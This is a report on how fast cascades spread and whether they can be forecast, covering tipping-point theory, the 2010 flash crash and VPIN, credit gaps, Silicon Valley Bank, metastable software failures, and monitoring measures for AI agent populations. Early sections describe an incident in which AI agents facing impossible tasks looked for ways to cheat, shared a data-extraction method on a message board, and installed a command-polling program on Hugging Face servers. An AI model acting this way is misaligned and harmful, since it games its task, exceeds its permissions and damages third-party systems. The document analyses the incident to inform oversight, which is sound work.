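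An agent can still trigger a process that runs much faster than it does. An agent that decides on each trade individually might place an order every few seconds, and a person watching could stop it after a handful of mistakes. An agent with permission to change the settings of a router like Knight's may take a minute to decide on a change, but if the change is wrong, the router can send thousands of bad orders before the agent has read the first result. Likewise, an agent that edited a policy in a system like Google's could put a fault into every region within seconds.

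If one of an agent's actions sets off many further steps, and none of them waits for the agent or a person, the steps run at the software's speed and the time available to respond depends on the software. A limit on how many orders the router can send, or a required approval before a setting takes effect, would slow the sequence down, so connecting an agent to fast software is safer if such a limit stays in place.

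The July attack included a mild version of this. The agents installed a small program on Hugging Face servers that checked for new commands every five seconds and ran them. One command could therefore reach every server running the program within about five seconds. That is too fast for a person to intervene between one server and the next, although it is thousands of times slower than a trading router.

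### How quickly trouble spreads between agents

The ExploitGym agents also left a rare timed record of behaviour spreading from agent to agent outside a simulation. One agent posted a request for help late on 8 July, on what became the main message board. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted within three hours and 76 within six. Starting from one agent, the number doubled about every 31 minutes on average in the first three hours. That is close to Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes and more than two hundred times slower than Slammer's 8.5 seconds. Over the next three hours, growth slowed sharply, to a pace at which doubling would take almost six hours. The later rise to about 1,200 came partly from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July.

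The attack spread within a day among agents already on the board. About 20 percent were taking part in work against Hugging Face when one of them confirmed, early on 11 July, that it could extract data from a server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Participation climbed quickly from around 06:00, hundreds more agents switched to the attack around midday, and the great majority had joined by the afternoon. Agents that found the board later in the day joined the attack very soon after arriving.

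This resembles a cascade, since each success gave other agents a reason and the means to join. It differs from a worm in that many of the agents reading the message board had received impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. Agents without that pressure might have ignored the messages. The times are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them, relying heavily on AI models to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

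It is also unclear how long the attack would have lasted if nothing had interrupted it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Luck may therefore have played a large part in how long the attack lasted.

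Simulations of trouble spreading between agents often measure time in rounds, in which each agent gets a turn to send or receive messages. It is hard to tell from a number of rounds whether people could respond in time without knowing how long each round lasts. For example, if the number of affected agents starts at one and doubles every round, it passes 1,200 after 11 rounds. If each round lasts 22 seconds, the average gap between actions in the Hugging Face attack, that takes about four minutes. If each round lasts 31 minutes, the early doubling time on the message board, it takes nearly six hours. An operator who needs ten minutes to respond would be too late in the first case but have plenty of time in the second.

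Nobody appears to have documented a real cascade among language-model agents that ran in milliseconds. The July agents passed discoveries to one another over minutes and hours, because each recipient had to find a message, interpret it and try the method itself. A much faster cascade would probably have to spread through ordinary software, with the agents only starting it or supplying its instructions. An operator could not reliably judge the speed of such a cascade from logs of the agents' conversations, and would need to know how quickly the connected software could act.

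## Can the trigger itself be forecast?

The speed of a cascade would matter much less if people knew when it would start. An operator who knew that the invented half-second cascade would begin at noon could switch the network off at five to twelve. Whether anyone can predict the start depends on what triggers the cascade. Research on sudden shifts in the climate and in ecosystems offers a useful way to classify the possible triggers.

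### Four routes into a cascade

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, separated slow drift, random disturbance and overly fast change. Later work added the sudden shock. In terms of the ball in its valley:

- In a slow drift, the valley flattens until it can no longer hold the ball.
- In a random escape, the valley keeps its shape, but a chance run of small knocks carries the ball over the ridge.
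- If conditions change too fast, the valley may stay as deep as ever but slide sideways, so that the ball falls behind and ends up on the wrong side of the ridge.
- In a shock, one large push throws the ball out. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) mentions theoretical work on networks of plants and pollinators, in which abruptly removing a key species makes the whole network collapse.

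A system's own past can suggest when it will tip only if slow drift is the trigger. The system recovers from disturbances more slowly as it nears the threshold, so a forecaster can measure that trend and extend it. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that, near the most commonly studied kind of threshold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero if the background condition changes at a steady pace. The estimated date will be wrong if that change later speeds up or reverses. Du Plessis and colleagues also want every forecast to cover a fixed period, because nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time.

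For change that is too fast, Ashwin and colleagues work out the limit in a simple model. The system keeps moving towards its resting point, but the resting point is moving too. If it moves steadily, the system trails behind it by

lag = speed of the resting point × recovery time

where recovery time means the time a small displacement takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its size. The system tips if the lag exceeds the distance to the ridge. Suppose the ridge is 4 units away and recovery takes three days. A resting point moving at 1 unit a day gives a lag of 3 units, which is safe. At 1.5 units a day the lag would reach 4.5 units, and the system tips on the way there. Recovery time is three days in both cases, so measuring it would reveal nothing wrong. Real valleys can be less forgiving, because the pull towards the bottom may weaken as the ball climbs. In one of Ashwin and colleagues'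 examples, this cuts the highest safe speed to a quarter of the simple estimate.

Du Plessis and colleagues point out that warning of this kind of failure requires a reliable model of the system and knowledge of how conditions will change. That may be feasible where people control the pace of change, for example by deciding how quickly to add load to a network.

Forecasting a shock requires information from outside the system. Someone who measures only a lake gets no warning of a storm that a weather forecaster may predict days ahead. Boettiger and colleagues note that managers cannot predict shifts with external causes if their remit excludes those causes, and suggest drawing the boundaries of the problem more carefully. Deliberate shocks are harder to forecast because an attacker can keep the date secret and may strike when the system is already weak.

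Operators know the dates of some shocks in advance because their own changes cause them. Google made the policy change that set off its outage, and Knight Capital knew which morning its new trading code would go live. Neither company could have known that its change would trigger a failure without first finding the fault, but each could have had people and a tested off switch ready whenever it changed something important. This precaution helps less if changes happen all day, as they probably do at Google.

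### How fragility changes the odds

For random escapes, physicists have a formula that connects fragility to the chance of failure. It describes a ball that rolls downhill while small random pushes jostle it:

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW

Here x is the ball's position, V(x) is the height of the ground, V′(x) is its slope, dW is a random push and ε is the strength of the noise. The barrier, ΔV, is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews several ways to work out how long the ball takes to escape, including the one below.

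1. When the noise is weak, the chance that the ball follows a particular path is roughly exp(−I/2ε). The cost of the path, I, is ½∫(ẋ + V′)² dt, where ẋ is the ball's velocity. Rolling downhill costs nothing, because then ẋ = −V′.
2. For a path from the valley floor to the ridge, the same cost equals ½∫(ẋ − V′)² dt + 2ΔV. The integral cannot be negative, so no escape costs less than 2ΔV. The cheapest escapes come very close to that by climbing at the speed at which the ball would have rolled down.
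3. The chance of escape during a fixed stretch of time is therefore about exp(−2ΔV/2ε), or exp(−ΔV/ε). Each stretch is a fresh attempt, so the average number of stretches needed is one divided by that chance.

The escape rate, which is one divided by the average wait, is then

rate ≈ A · exp(−ΔV/ε)

The prefactor A depends on how sharply the ground curves at the valley floor and at the ridge.

If the ratio of barrier to noise, ΔV/ε, falls from 10 to 5 while A stays the same, the rate rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. An average wait of about two and a half years would shrink to 148 hours. Even then, the chance that the cascade starts in any given second would be only about two in a million.

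| Period | Chance of a cascade, ratio 10 | Chance of a cascade, ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One second | About 1 in 79 million | About 1 in 530,000 |
| One hour | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| One day | 0.1% | 15% |
| One week | 0.8% | 68% |

The average wait of 148 hours doesn't give the date of the next cascade either. Berglund explains that waiting times follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. In the example, one cascade in twenty would come within about eight hours, and another one in twenty would take more than eighteen days. A cascade also never becomes overdue, because after 148 quiet hours the average remaining wait is still 148 hours.

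An operator who knows this should restore the barrier as soon as possible. If a week of operation isn't worth a 68 percent chance of collapse, the operator should switch the network off until the barrier is restored.

The ratio halves if the barrier halves or the noise doubles, so an operator who monitors only the barrier can miss a rise in fragility. Keeping A constant is also a simplification. In the simplest model of a tipping threshold, halving the barrier also flattens the curves at the floor and the ridge by about a fifth, so the rate rises by a factor of about 118 instead of 148. The formula is most accurate when the barrier is much larger than the noise, and it assumes many small independent pushes, so it doesn't cover a single huge shock. It is hard to see how anyone would measure the barrier for a stock market, but even without exact numbers, the formula shows that a fairly small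 loss of stability can multiply the risk.

### Catching the escape as it begins

A detector might still catch a random escape in its first moments. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings selected simulated runs that had tipped purely by chance and found that fluctuations often grew larger and more persistent shortly beforehand. The ecologist J. M. Drake then proposed using that pattern as a forecast.

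Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* by simulating two models, one of which had only one stable state and so could not tip into another. The pattern appeared before large swings in both models, so it indicated that a large swing was under way, whether or not a collapse would follow.

The swing also leaves little time. According to Boettiger and Hastings, the average wait for a swing of size d, with noise of strength σ, grows like exp(d²/σ²), while the swing's duration grows only like log(d/σ). If d rises from twice σ to three times σ, the wait grows about 148-fold, but the swing takes only about 60 percent longer. The warning and the response must both happen during the swing. A slow ecosystem may allow enough time for that, but in a computer network a machine would have to do both.

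Some neural networks have predicted tipping better than the usual warning signs. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of a large system of Atlantic currents, reports that signs of slowing recovery do not detect random or overly fast tipping, and that earlier networks had more success predicting both. Du Plessis and colleagues agree that networks can give good warnings, sometimes earlier than the older methods, but add that the networks remain prone to false alarms, especially on cases unlike their training data.

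These results need not contradict Boettiger and Hastings, because a network could succeed by detecting a shallow valley or an escape that has already begun. In the model behind the escape formula, each random push is independent of earlier ones, so no analysis of past data can predict when the next fatal run of pushes will begin.

The 2012 paper's title refers to the courtroom mistake of confusing the chance that an innocent person would match a description with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. A researcher makes the same mistake by collecting past collapses, finding a signal before each and concluding that the signal predicts collapse. To support any claimed forecast, the researcher also has to count how often the signal appeared without a collapse.

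### Did VPIN forecast the crash of May 2010?

Perhaps the boldest claim to have forecast a fast trigger concerns 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour. In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that their measure, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN), captured growing danger in the hours and days beforehand.

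VPIN estimates how lopsided trading has become. The original version divides trading in a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index into buckets of equal volume, each about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. It labels each minute's entire volume as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell, then averages the imbalance between the two over recent buckets. A large imbalance may mean that some traders know something the others don't. Firms that stand ready to buy and sell lose money to such traders and may withdraw. Their withdrawal would leave few buyers when prices start to fall, so even on its designers' account, VPIN mainly measures how fragile the market is.

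Their published timeline put VPIN in the top 10 percent of its readings by 11:55 New York time, in the top 5 percent by 13:08 and at its highest level ever by 14:30. The crash began at 14:32. López de Prado told Bloomberg that the measure could have anticipated "a high probability of a liquidity-induced event" two hours ahead.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from trading records starting in January 2008. They confirmed that it rose from below 0.40 earlier in the day to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had passed 0.53 on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and it reached a record high only after the crash was over.

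They also found that VPIN rises when trading gets busier, even if buying and selling are no more lopsided. In busy periods a bucket fills within a few minutes, and every trade in a given minute gets the same label, either buying or selling. If a coin toss decided each minute's label, the average imbalance would be about 18 percent in a bucket of twenty equally busy minutes, but 50 percent in a bucket of two. When Andersen and Bondarenko replaced the minutes with blocks of equal volume, high VPIN coincided with calmer prices instead of more volatile ones.

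Easley and colleagues replied in 2012 that the critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". By then they preferred a newer version of VPIN, which estimates buying and selling from the size of each price change. In their published 2014 reply, they called the critique incorrect and said independent research had refuted it. They also argued that isolated higher readings in the past did not matter, because VPIN had stayed above its 99 percent level for more than an hour before the crash.

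Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) dispute that figure in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*. By their calculation, the original version was at its 95.3 percent level an hour before the crash, and the newer one was at its 78.7 percent level. The original had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days, and the newer version had stayed above its own on 131. VPIN produces about fifty readings a day, so the newer version reached even its 99 percent level on about eight days a year. It reached its 90 percent level, which the designers had once suggested as a possible trigger for a trading halt, on about one day in six.

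In response to the independent research, Andersen and Bondarenko accept that high VPIN tends to precede volatile prices. But volatile periods tend to continue, and the newer version of VPIN is calculated from price changes. VPIN added no predictive power once they accounted for current volatility. They also questioned the research's independence, since López de Prado was affiliated with the laboratory that produced it.

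The critics have the better case on whether VPIN forecast the crash. Avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy requires the count of earlier days that they made, and calling those days isolated does not explain why an alarm on any of them would have deserved less attention. Their figures are still consistent with a weaker claim, that a crash is more likely on days when VPIN is high. The sample contains about 606 days up to and including the crash, and VPIN passed 0.53 on 27 of them. One crash in those 27 days is about 22 times the average daily rate for the sample. But that estimate rests on a single crash, which VPIN's designers already knew about. Even if it were right, 26 of the 27 alarms would have been false.

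### When the warning is the trigger

In finance, people's reactions to a forecast can themselves be the cascade, whereas a forecast about a lake changes the lake only if people act on it. Du Plessis and colleagues say that knowing a tipping event is coming can bring on its effects long before the event itself, and they give financial systems as an example.

For example, a hypothetical bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash and $90 million in loans. Borrowers will repay the loans in full if the bank can wait, but it would get only 75 cents on the dollar by selling them in a hurry. If depositors withdraw $50 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells $40 million of loans to raise the other $30 million. It then has $50 million in loans and owes $50 million, so it just survives. If they withdraw any more, it cannot repay everyone who stayed.

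A depositor who expects less than half the money to leave can safely stay, but one who expects more than half to leave should get out first. If a regulator publishes a warning that the bank looks fragile, every depositor hears it and knows the others have too. Even those who think the bank is sound may withdraw because they expect others to. If they do, the warning is itself the trigger, so it gives no advance notice of the run. The point of no return comes when half the deposits have gone.

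If a public warning causes a bank to fail, the warning will look accurate afterwards, even if the bank would have survived without it. A warning that leads people to fix a problem may look like a false alarm. Both effects make the track record of public warnings hard to interpret.

VPIN could have had a similar effect if traders had widely adopted it. Easley and colleagues proposed a financial contract based on VPIN, hoping that firms would stay in the market if they could use it to manage their risks. But a firm that saw a high reading could also protect itself by withdrawing, and if many firms did so at once, they would cause the shortage of buyers that VPIN was supposed to warn about.

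A published warning is safer if it comes with a remedy. If a central bank promised to lend the invented bank the full $90 million against its loans, the bank could repay every depositor and nobody would need to hurry. The regulator could instead warn only the bank. That would avoid a run as long as the warning stayed secret, but it would leave depositors exposed to a risk they didn't know about.

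## Can slowly building fragility be measured early enough?

Fragility can build for years before something triggers a failure. Measuring it early may give even a slow institution time to act, although the measurement doesn't show when the failure will happen. Ecologists usually check whether a system is recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Economists and engineers more often measure the strain directly, for example by how much a country has borrowed or how much spare capacity a computer service has left.

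### Why a system slows down

Near the bottom of a valley, the pull back towards the centre is roughly proportional to how far the ball has moved, so the equation for a jostled ball simplifies to

dx = −r·x dt + σ dW

where x is the distance from the bottom, r is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the knocks and dW is a random push. The equation gives three quantities that an observer can measure:

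- Recovery time is 1/r, because a displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt).
- Autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, is e^(−rΔ) if the measurements are a time Δ apart.
- Variance, which measures the size of the fluctuations, is σ²/2r.

As the valley flattens, r falls towards zero, and recovery time, autocorrelation and variance all rise. If somebody measures a lake every week while its recovery time lengthens from one week to four, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78 and variance quadruples. The observer can therefore look for slowing in ordinary records, without deliberately disturbing the lake.

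Most of the increase in recovery time comes late, because the square of the recovery rate r falls steadily to zero. In a lake that starts sixteen years from its threshold, recovery time has only doubled when four years remain, and has quadrupled when one year remains.

Measurement uses up some of those years. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations for each estimate of variance or autocorrelation. With monthly sampling, each estimate takes two and a half to just over four years of data. Sampling more often helps only up to a point, because measurements taken much closer together than the recovery time largely repeat each other.

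The signals can also mislead. If the weather becomes more variable, σ rises and so does the variance, even though the valley has not changed. Replacing a sensor can have a similar effect. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also describe models in which the valley narrows instead of flattening as the system approaches the threshold. The system then recovers faster, so variance and autocorrelation fall, and an observer who expects them to rise would conclude that the danger was receding.

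### How often the signals are wrong

The signals have worked in experiments where researchers controlled the cause of the change. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a lake to which researchers gradually added a predatory fish over three years. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished shifting. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace, Batt and colleagues, 2017) describes a lake that researchers fertilised until the signals passed preset limits. The algae declined after they stopped, while a lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. In both experiments, the researchers knew which lake was under pressure and could remove the pressure immediately. A manager who has to persuade hundreds of farms to use less fertiliser would need a much earlier signal.

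Most managers also have only one record and don't know whether the system is heading for a threshold. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) estimated how often the signals would mislead managers in this position, using three records: 40 measurements of a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, 16 of water fleas that experimenters pushed towards collapse, and 121 from an ice-core record of an ancient glaciation.

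They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system steadily approaching a threshold. They then simulated each model 500 times and checked how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two sets. They also tested a more demanding method, which compares how well the two models fit the data. The table shows the share of approaching collapses that each method detected when 5 percent of stable systems set off a false alarm.

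| Record | Rising variance | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance was about as likely to set off an alarm in a stable system as in one approaching collapse, so the alarm carried almost no information. Using it to catch 90 percent of approaching collapses would have caused false alarms in 49, 81 and 93 percent of the stable simulations for the three systems. At the same detection rate, comparing models gave no false alarms for the ice core, but gave them in 55 percent of the stable simulations based on the artificial population.

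These are favourable conditions, because the simulated systems behaved as the theory assumes. How far a manager can trust an alarm also depends on how rare real collapses are. If 5 lakes in 100 are approaching a threshold, a method that detects 61 percent of them and has a 5 percent false alarm rate will raise about three genuine alarms and five false ones.

### Nine real lakes

Another problem is that many sudden changes in real lakes don't involve a tipping threshold. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied long-term plankton records from nine lakes in several countries. They analysed the microscopic algae and the small animals that eat them separately, which gave eighteen cases. To identify threshold crossings, they looked for an abrupt change over time, an abrupt response to a small change in conditions,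 and signs that the lake could settle into either of two states under the same conditions. Only four cases met the criteria. Some other lakes had also changed abruptly, but apparently for different reasons.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether warning methods could tell which records were approaching a threshold, using only data from before any transition. The test included 44 series that led to a transition and 242 that did not. For each method, they chose the way of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave it the best chance of success.

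The best approach combined several plankton series and added new data to a growing record. It was right about 59 percent of the time with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data. Even the yearly result had a 95 percent credible interval of 47 to 87 percent, so it might have been no better than a coin toss. A common older method, which follows one series through a fixed-length window, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data. Short records may partly explain this. The series covered 9 to 30 years, so with one measurement a year, even the longest barely met the guideline of 30 to 50 observations for a single estimate.

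A high detection rate can be misleading if the method also raises many false alarms. One version of EWSNet, a neural network, correctly identified 92 percent of the monthly series that led to a transition but only 20 percent of those that did not. Another version, whose training data was scaled differently, identified 12 and 77 percent respectively. Neither would help a manager much, although O’Brien and colleagues note that the first could have some use where missing a collapse would be far worse than acting unnecessarily.

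O'Brien and colleagues call their classification of the lakes a "best guess", and they didn't tune EWSNet to each lake as its designers recommend. The individual plankton groups they measured may have been poor guides to the state of a whole lake. But managers face these difficulties too, so the results are a fair test of the signals as a general-purpose alarm. The success rates also don't measure how early a correct warning came, so a method could score perfectly even if its warnings came too late to use.

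### Credit before banking crises

Economists who study banking crises often measure strain directly. Their best-known measure is the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares a country's private debt with its own past trend:

gap = credit as a percentage of GDP − long-run trend of that percentage

If households and companies owe 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points. A wide gap suggests that borrowing has grown faster than the economy can support. This signal doesn't require the financial system to recover more slowly from disturbances, the way a lake might.

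Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, judged such indicators by whether policymakers could use them. They required a signal at least a year and a half before a crisis, because data arrive late, officials usually watch a trend before acting, and banks need time to comply. They wanted the signal no more than five years ahead, because acting too early has costs and may weaken support for the policy. The credit gap performed best at the longer horizons. The share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt was more informative closer to a crisis, but by then there may be too little time for slow policy responses.

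One of those measures is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion of capital that regulators can require banks to build in good times and let them use in bad ones. Guidance from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, links the buffer to the credit gap. The suggested buffer starts to rise from zero when the gap passes 2 percentage points, and reaches 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. Between those limits,

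buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

so a gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25 percent. The formula is only a guide, and regulators can depart from it.

Banks normally get up to 12 months to meet an increase in the buffer. If the signal comes 18 months before a crisis, the authorities have about six months to collect the data, agree on a decision and announce it. If they take nine, the buffer will still be incomplete when the crisis starts. In December 2019, the Bank of England announced that the British buffer would rise from 1 percent to 2 percent in December 2020, as a general precaution and not in response to a wide credit gap. The pandemic arrived in March 2020, and the Bank cut the requirement to zero with immediate effect. Banks could use the 1 percent they already had, but the increase had not yet taken effect.

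The gap is also harder to measure at the time than in hindsight. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the US gap were often as large as the gap itself. Most of the error came from estimating the trend at the end of the record, where regulators have to make decisions before anyone knows whether a rise in borrowing will last. There is still better evidence that the gap is useful than there is for the lake signals, because economists have tested it across many countries and crises with a minimum lead time in mind. But it measures a whole economy, so it can't show which bank will fail.

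### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can examine a single bank much more closely. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Supervisors had already recorded many of its weaknesses. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review in which it blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors.

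Some of the fragility was easy to measure. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review, reports that 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with 41 percent at other large banks. More than half of its deposits came from companies backed by venture capital, so many depositors shared the same investors and heard the same news. The bank had also invested heavily in long-term securities. Its biggest portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage point rise in interest rates cut its market value by roughly 6 percent.

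Other measures were reassuring. SVB's main capital ratio was 12 percent, above the 10 percent average of its peers. Most of its deposits counted as reliable under a common measure of stable funding, although they were in large uninsured accounts. Supervisors rated the bank's liquidity, or ability to meet withdrawals, as "Strong" until August 2022.

They did record problems, in formal findings that require a bank to fix a weakness, as well as in ratings and internal memos. The Federal Reserve lists the dates:

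| Date | What supervisors recorded | Time before the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, including stress tests and the emergency funding plan | 16 months |
| 31 May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| 17 August 2022 | Lower ratings for management and for the bank overall | Nearly 7 months |
| 15 November 2022 | A finding on the bank's modelling of interest-rate risk | Nearly 4 months |
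| 1 December 2022 | A memo noting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | 14 weeks |

If the first of these counts as the warning and the start of the run as the point of no return, L was 16 months. R was longer, because the bank had only partly fixed its emergency funding plan when it failed.

Supervisors considered lowering the bank's management rating in autumn 2021, but a previous team had rated it satisfactory only months before. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they were reluctant to reverse that judgment without more examination work. The bank's strong profits also made its weaknesses seem less urgent. Supervisors did not lower the rating until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says they then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to specific repairs,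 and the bank failed before they delivered it. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting, and decisions usually needed agreement between the local Reserve Bank and the Board in Washington.

SVB's managers removed one of the warnings without reducing the risk behind it. The bank had been breaching its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it resolved a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. It also removed hedges that would have protected it as interest rates rose. Any measure of fragility can be made to understate the risk if the people it constrains can choose its assumptions.

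The run itself took about a day. On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. In 2008, Washington Mutual lost 10.1 percent of its deposits over 16 days, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

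SVB's announcement was an attempt to repair the bank, but it helped trigger the run. The same attempt might have caused much less alarm in November 2021, when supervisors issued the liquidity findings. The bank's share price peaked that month, and the bank had not yet built up the large losses of 2022. A repair that is safe early can become dangerous once people are looking for signs of trouble.

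Supervisors responded slowly, but they also misjudged the bank's fragility. They had 31 findings open when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Only seven directly concerned liquidity or interest-rate risk, and many of the rest were about computer systems and access controls. Supervisors didn't treat interest-rate risk as important until late 2022, and they underestimated the danger of having so many similar, uninsured depositors. Fixing every finding on time might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation for emergency borrowing would probably not have prevented the failure, but could have made it more orderly. To prevent it, supervisors would probably have had to make the bank reduce its risks while it was still profitable.

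### When a computer service is vulnerable

Computer engineers can sometimes calculate where fragility begins. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) describe services that fail after a brief disturbance and stay down after it ends. They distinguish the vulnerable state before the failure, the trigger, and the feedback that keeps the service down. They consider the feedback the root cause because many different triggers can start it.

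Retries are a common source of feedback. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. If a request gets no answer within two seconds, the sender tries once more and then gives up. A ten-second fault leaves a long queue, so requests start timing out and the senders repeat them, which raises the load to 1,200 requests a second. The database answers requests whose senders have already stopped waiting, and the queue keeps growing after the fault is over.

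If the normal load had been 400, retries would have raised it to only 800, and the queue would have cleared. The service is vulnerable when

normal load > capacity ÷ (1 + retries per request)

With one retry, the limit is 500 requests a second. A service handling 600 is already vulnerable, even though it looks healthy and seems to have 40 percent of its capacity to spare.

Watching how fast the database recovers from small disturbances would not reveal this vulnerability. After a one-second fault at a load of 600, the database clears the backlog in about a second and a half, and nobody waits long enough to retry. The feedback starts only when a fault lasts longer than the two-second limit. Engineers would have to calculate the vulnerability from the retry rule or test the service with a longer fault.

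In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations in public incident reports. They also counted at least 4 among 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Retries helped sustain more than half of the failures they studied. Huang and colleagues reproduced several types in test systems, so the evidence for the mechanism goes beyond explanations written after an outage. But public reports describe services that failed, so they can't show how often vulnerable services keep running without failing.

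That number could be large. Bronson and colleagues explain that many organisations deliberately run services in the vulnerable state because the spare capacity needed to avoid it is expensive. An alarm for vulnerability might then stay on for years. It would give plenty of lead time before any failure, but staff would soon learn to ignore it. The limit can also move suddenly. If somebody changes the retry rule in the example from one retry to three, the limit drops from 500 requests a second to 250, and a service that was safe at 400 becomes vulnerable.

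### What operators could measure among AI agents

Nobody has shown that a population of AI agents gradually loses its tendency to return to normal before a cascade, so operators have little reason to expect slowing recovery from small disturbances to warn them. They could measure several kinds of strain directly.

One is how many agents depend on the same model. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of agents running on each model, the chance that two randomly chosen agents share a model is

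p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

When 80 percent of agents use one model and two other models have 10 percent each, the sum of the squared shares is 0.66. Four models with equal shares give 0.25. A high figure means that a message or fault that misleads one agent may mislead most of them. A low figure is less informative, because different models can have the same weakness. Agents that look independent could behave alike, as SVB's depositors did despite holding separate accounts. Operators could make the same calculation for shared tools, cloud providers or stored credentials.

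Operators could also compare the load on each shared service with the load it could handle if failed requests were retried. This limit is harder to calculate for agents than for ordinary software. An agent that gets an error may rephrase its request, try another tool or start other agents to help, so one failure could create many extra requests. To measure this, an operator could briefly switch off a tool in a test environment and count the requests that follow. If each failed request leads to nine more, the service becomes vulnerable at a tenth of its capacity.

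Repeated failures might also be a sign that agents are under pressure to cheat. Before the attack on Hugging Face, a count of agents stuck on their tasks could have shown this pressure, though it would also have included agents that were harmlessly stuck.

An operator could estimate how easily trouble would spread by giving one agent a harmless test message and counting how many others pass it on. If each agent that receives it passes it to m others on average, and m is below 1, the message reaches about 1/(1 − m) agents in total. This total rises steeply as m approaches 1, from 2 agents when m is 0.5 to 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, the message may reach much of the population. The test could underestimate the danger, because agents might ignore a dull message but readily share a working way to cheat.

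Probably none of these measures has been properly tested on deployed agents. Researchers would need readings from before many cascades and from many quiet periods, as economists have for the credit gap, but very few cascades among agents have detailed public records. The retry limit has the best support, but that support comes from ordinary software. Simulations could provide more cases, though a measure that works on simulated agents might not work on real ones. O'Brien and colleagues note that ecological warning signals consistently work in simulations, but most of the signals they tested on real lakes did no better than chance.

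## How late can a response begin and still work?

Even a perfectly reliable warning is useless if it comes too late for the only available remedy. In 2009, two research groups used lake models to work out how much warning managers would need. In both models, the warning time needed depended heavily on how quickly people could remove the cause of the problem.

### Anglers and fallen trees

*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) models a lake with two kinds of fish. The larger kind, which anglers want, eats the smaller kind, but the smaller fish eat the larger fish's young. The lake can therefore settle into either of two states. While large fish are plentiful, they keep the number of small fish low enough for sufficient young to survive. If large fish become scarce, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that the large fish cannot recover.

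Anglers can push the lake into the second state by catching too many of the large fish. Homeowners can do the same by clearing trees from the shore, because young fish hide among trees that fall into shallow water. A regulator can cut angling quickly, but new trees on a cleared shore take decades to grow.

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) reports that if angling caused the shift, cutting the catch could still prevent a permanent change ten years after the shift began. If shoreline development caused it, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started.

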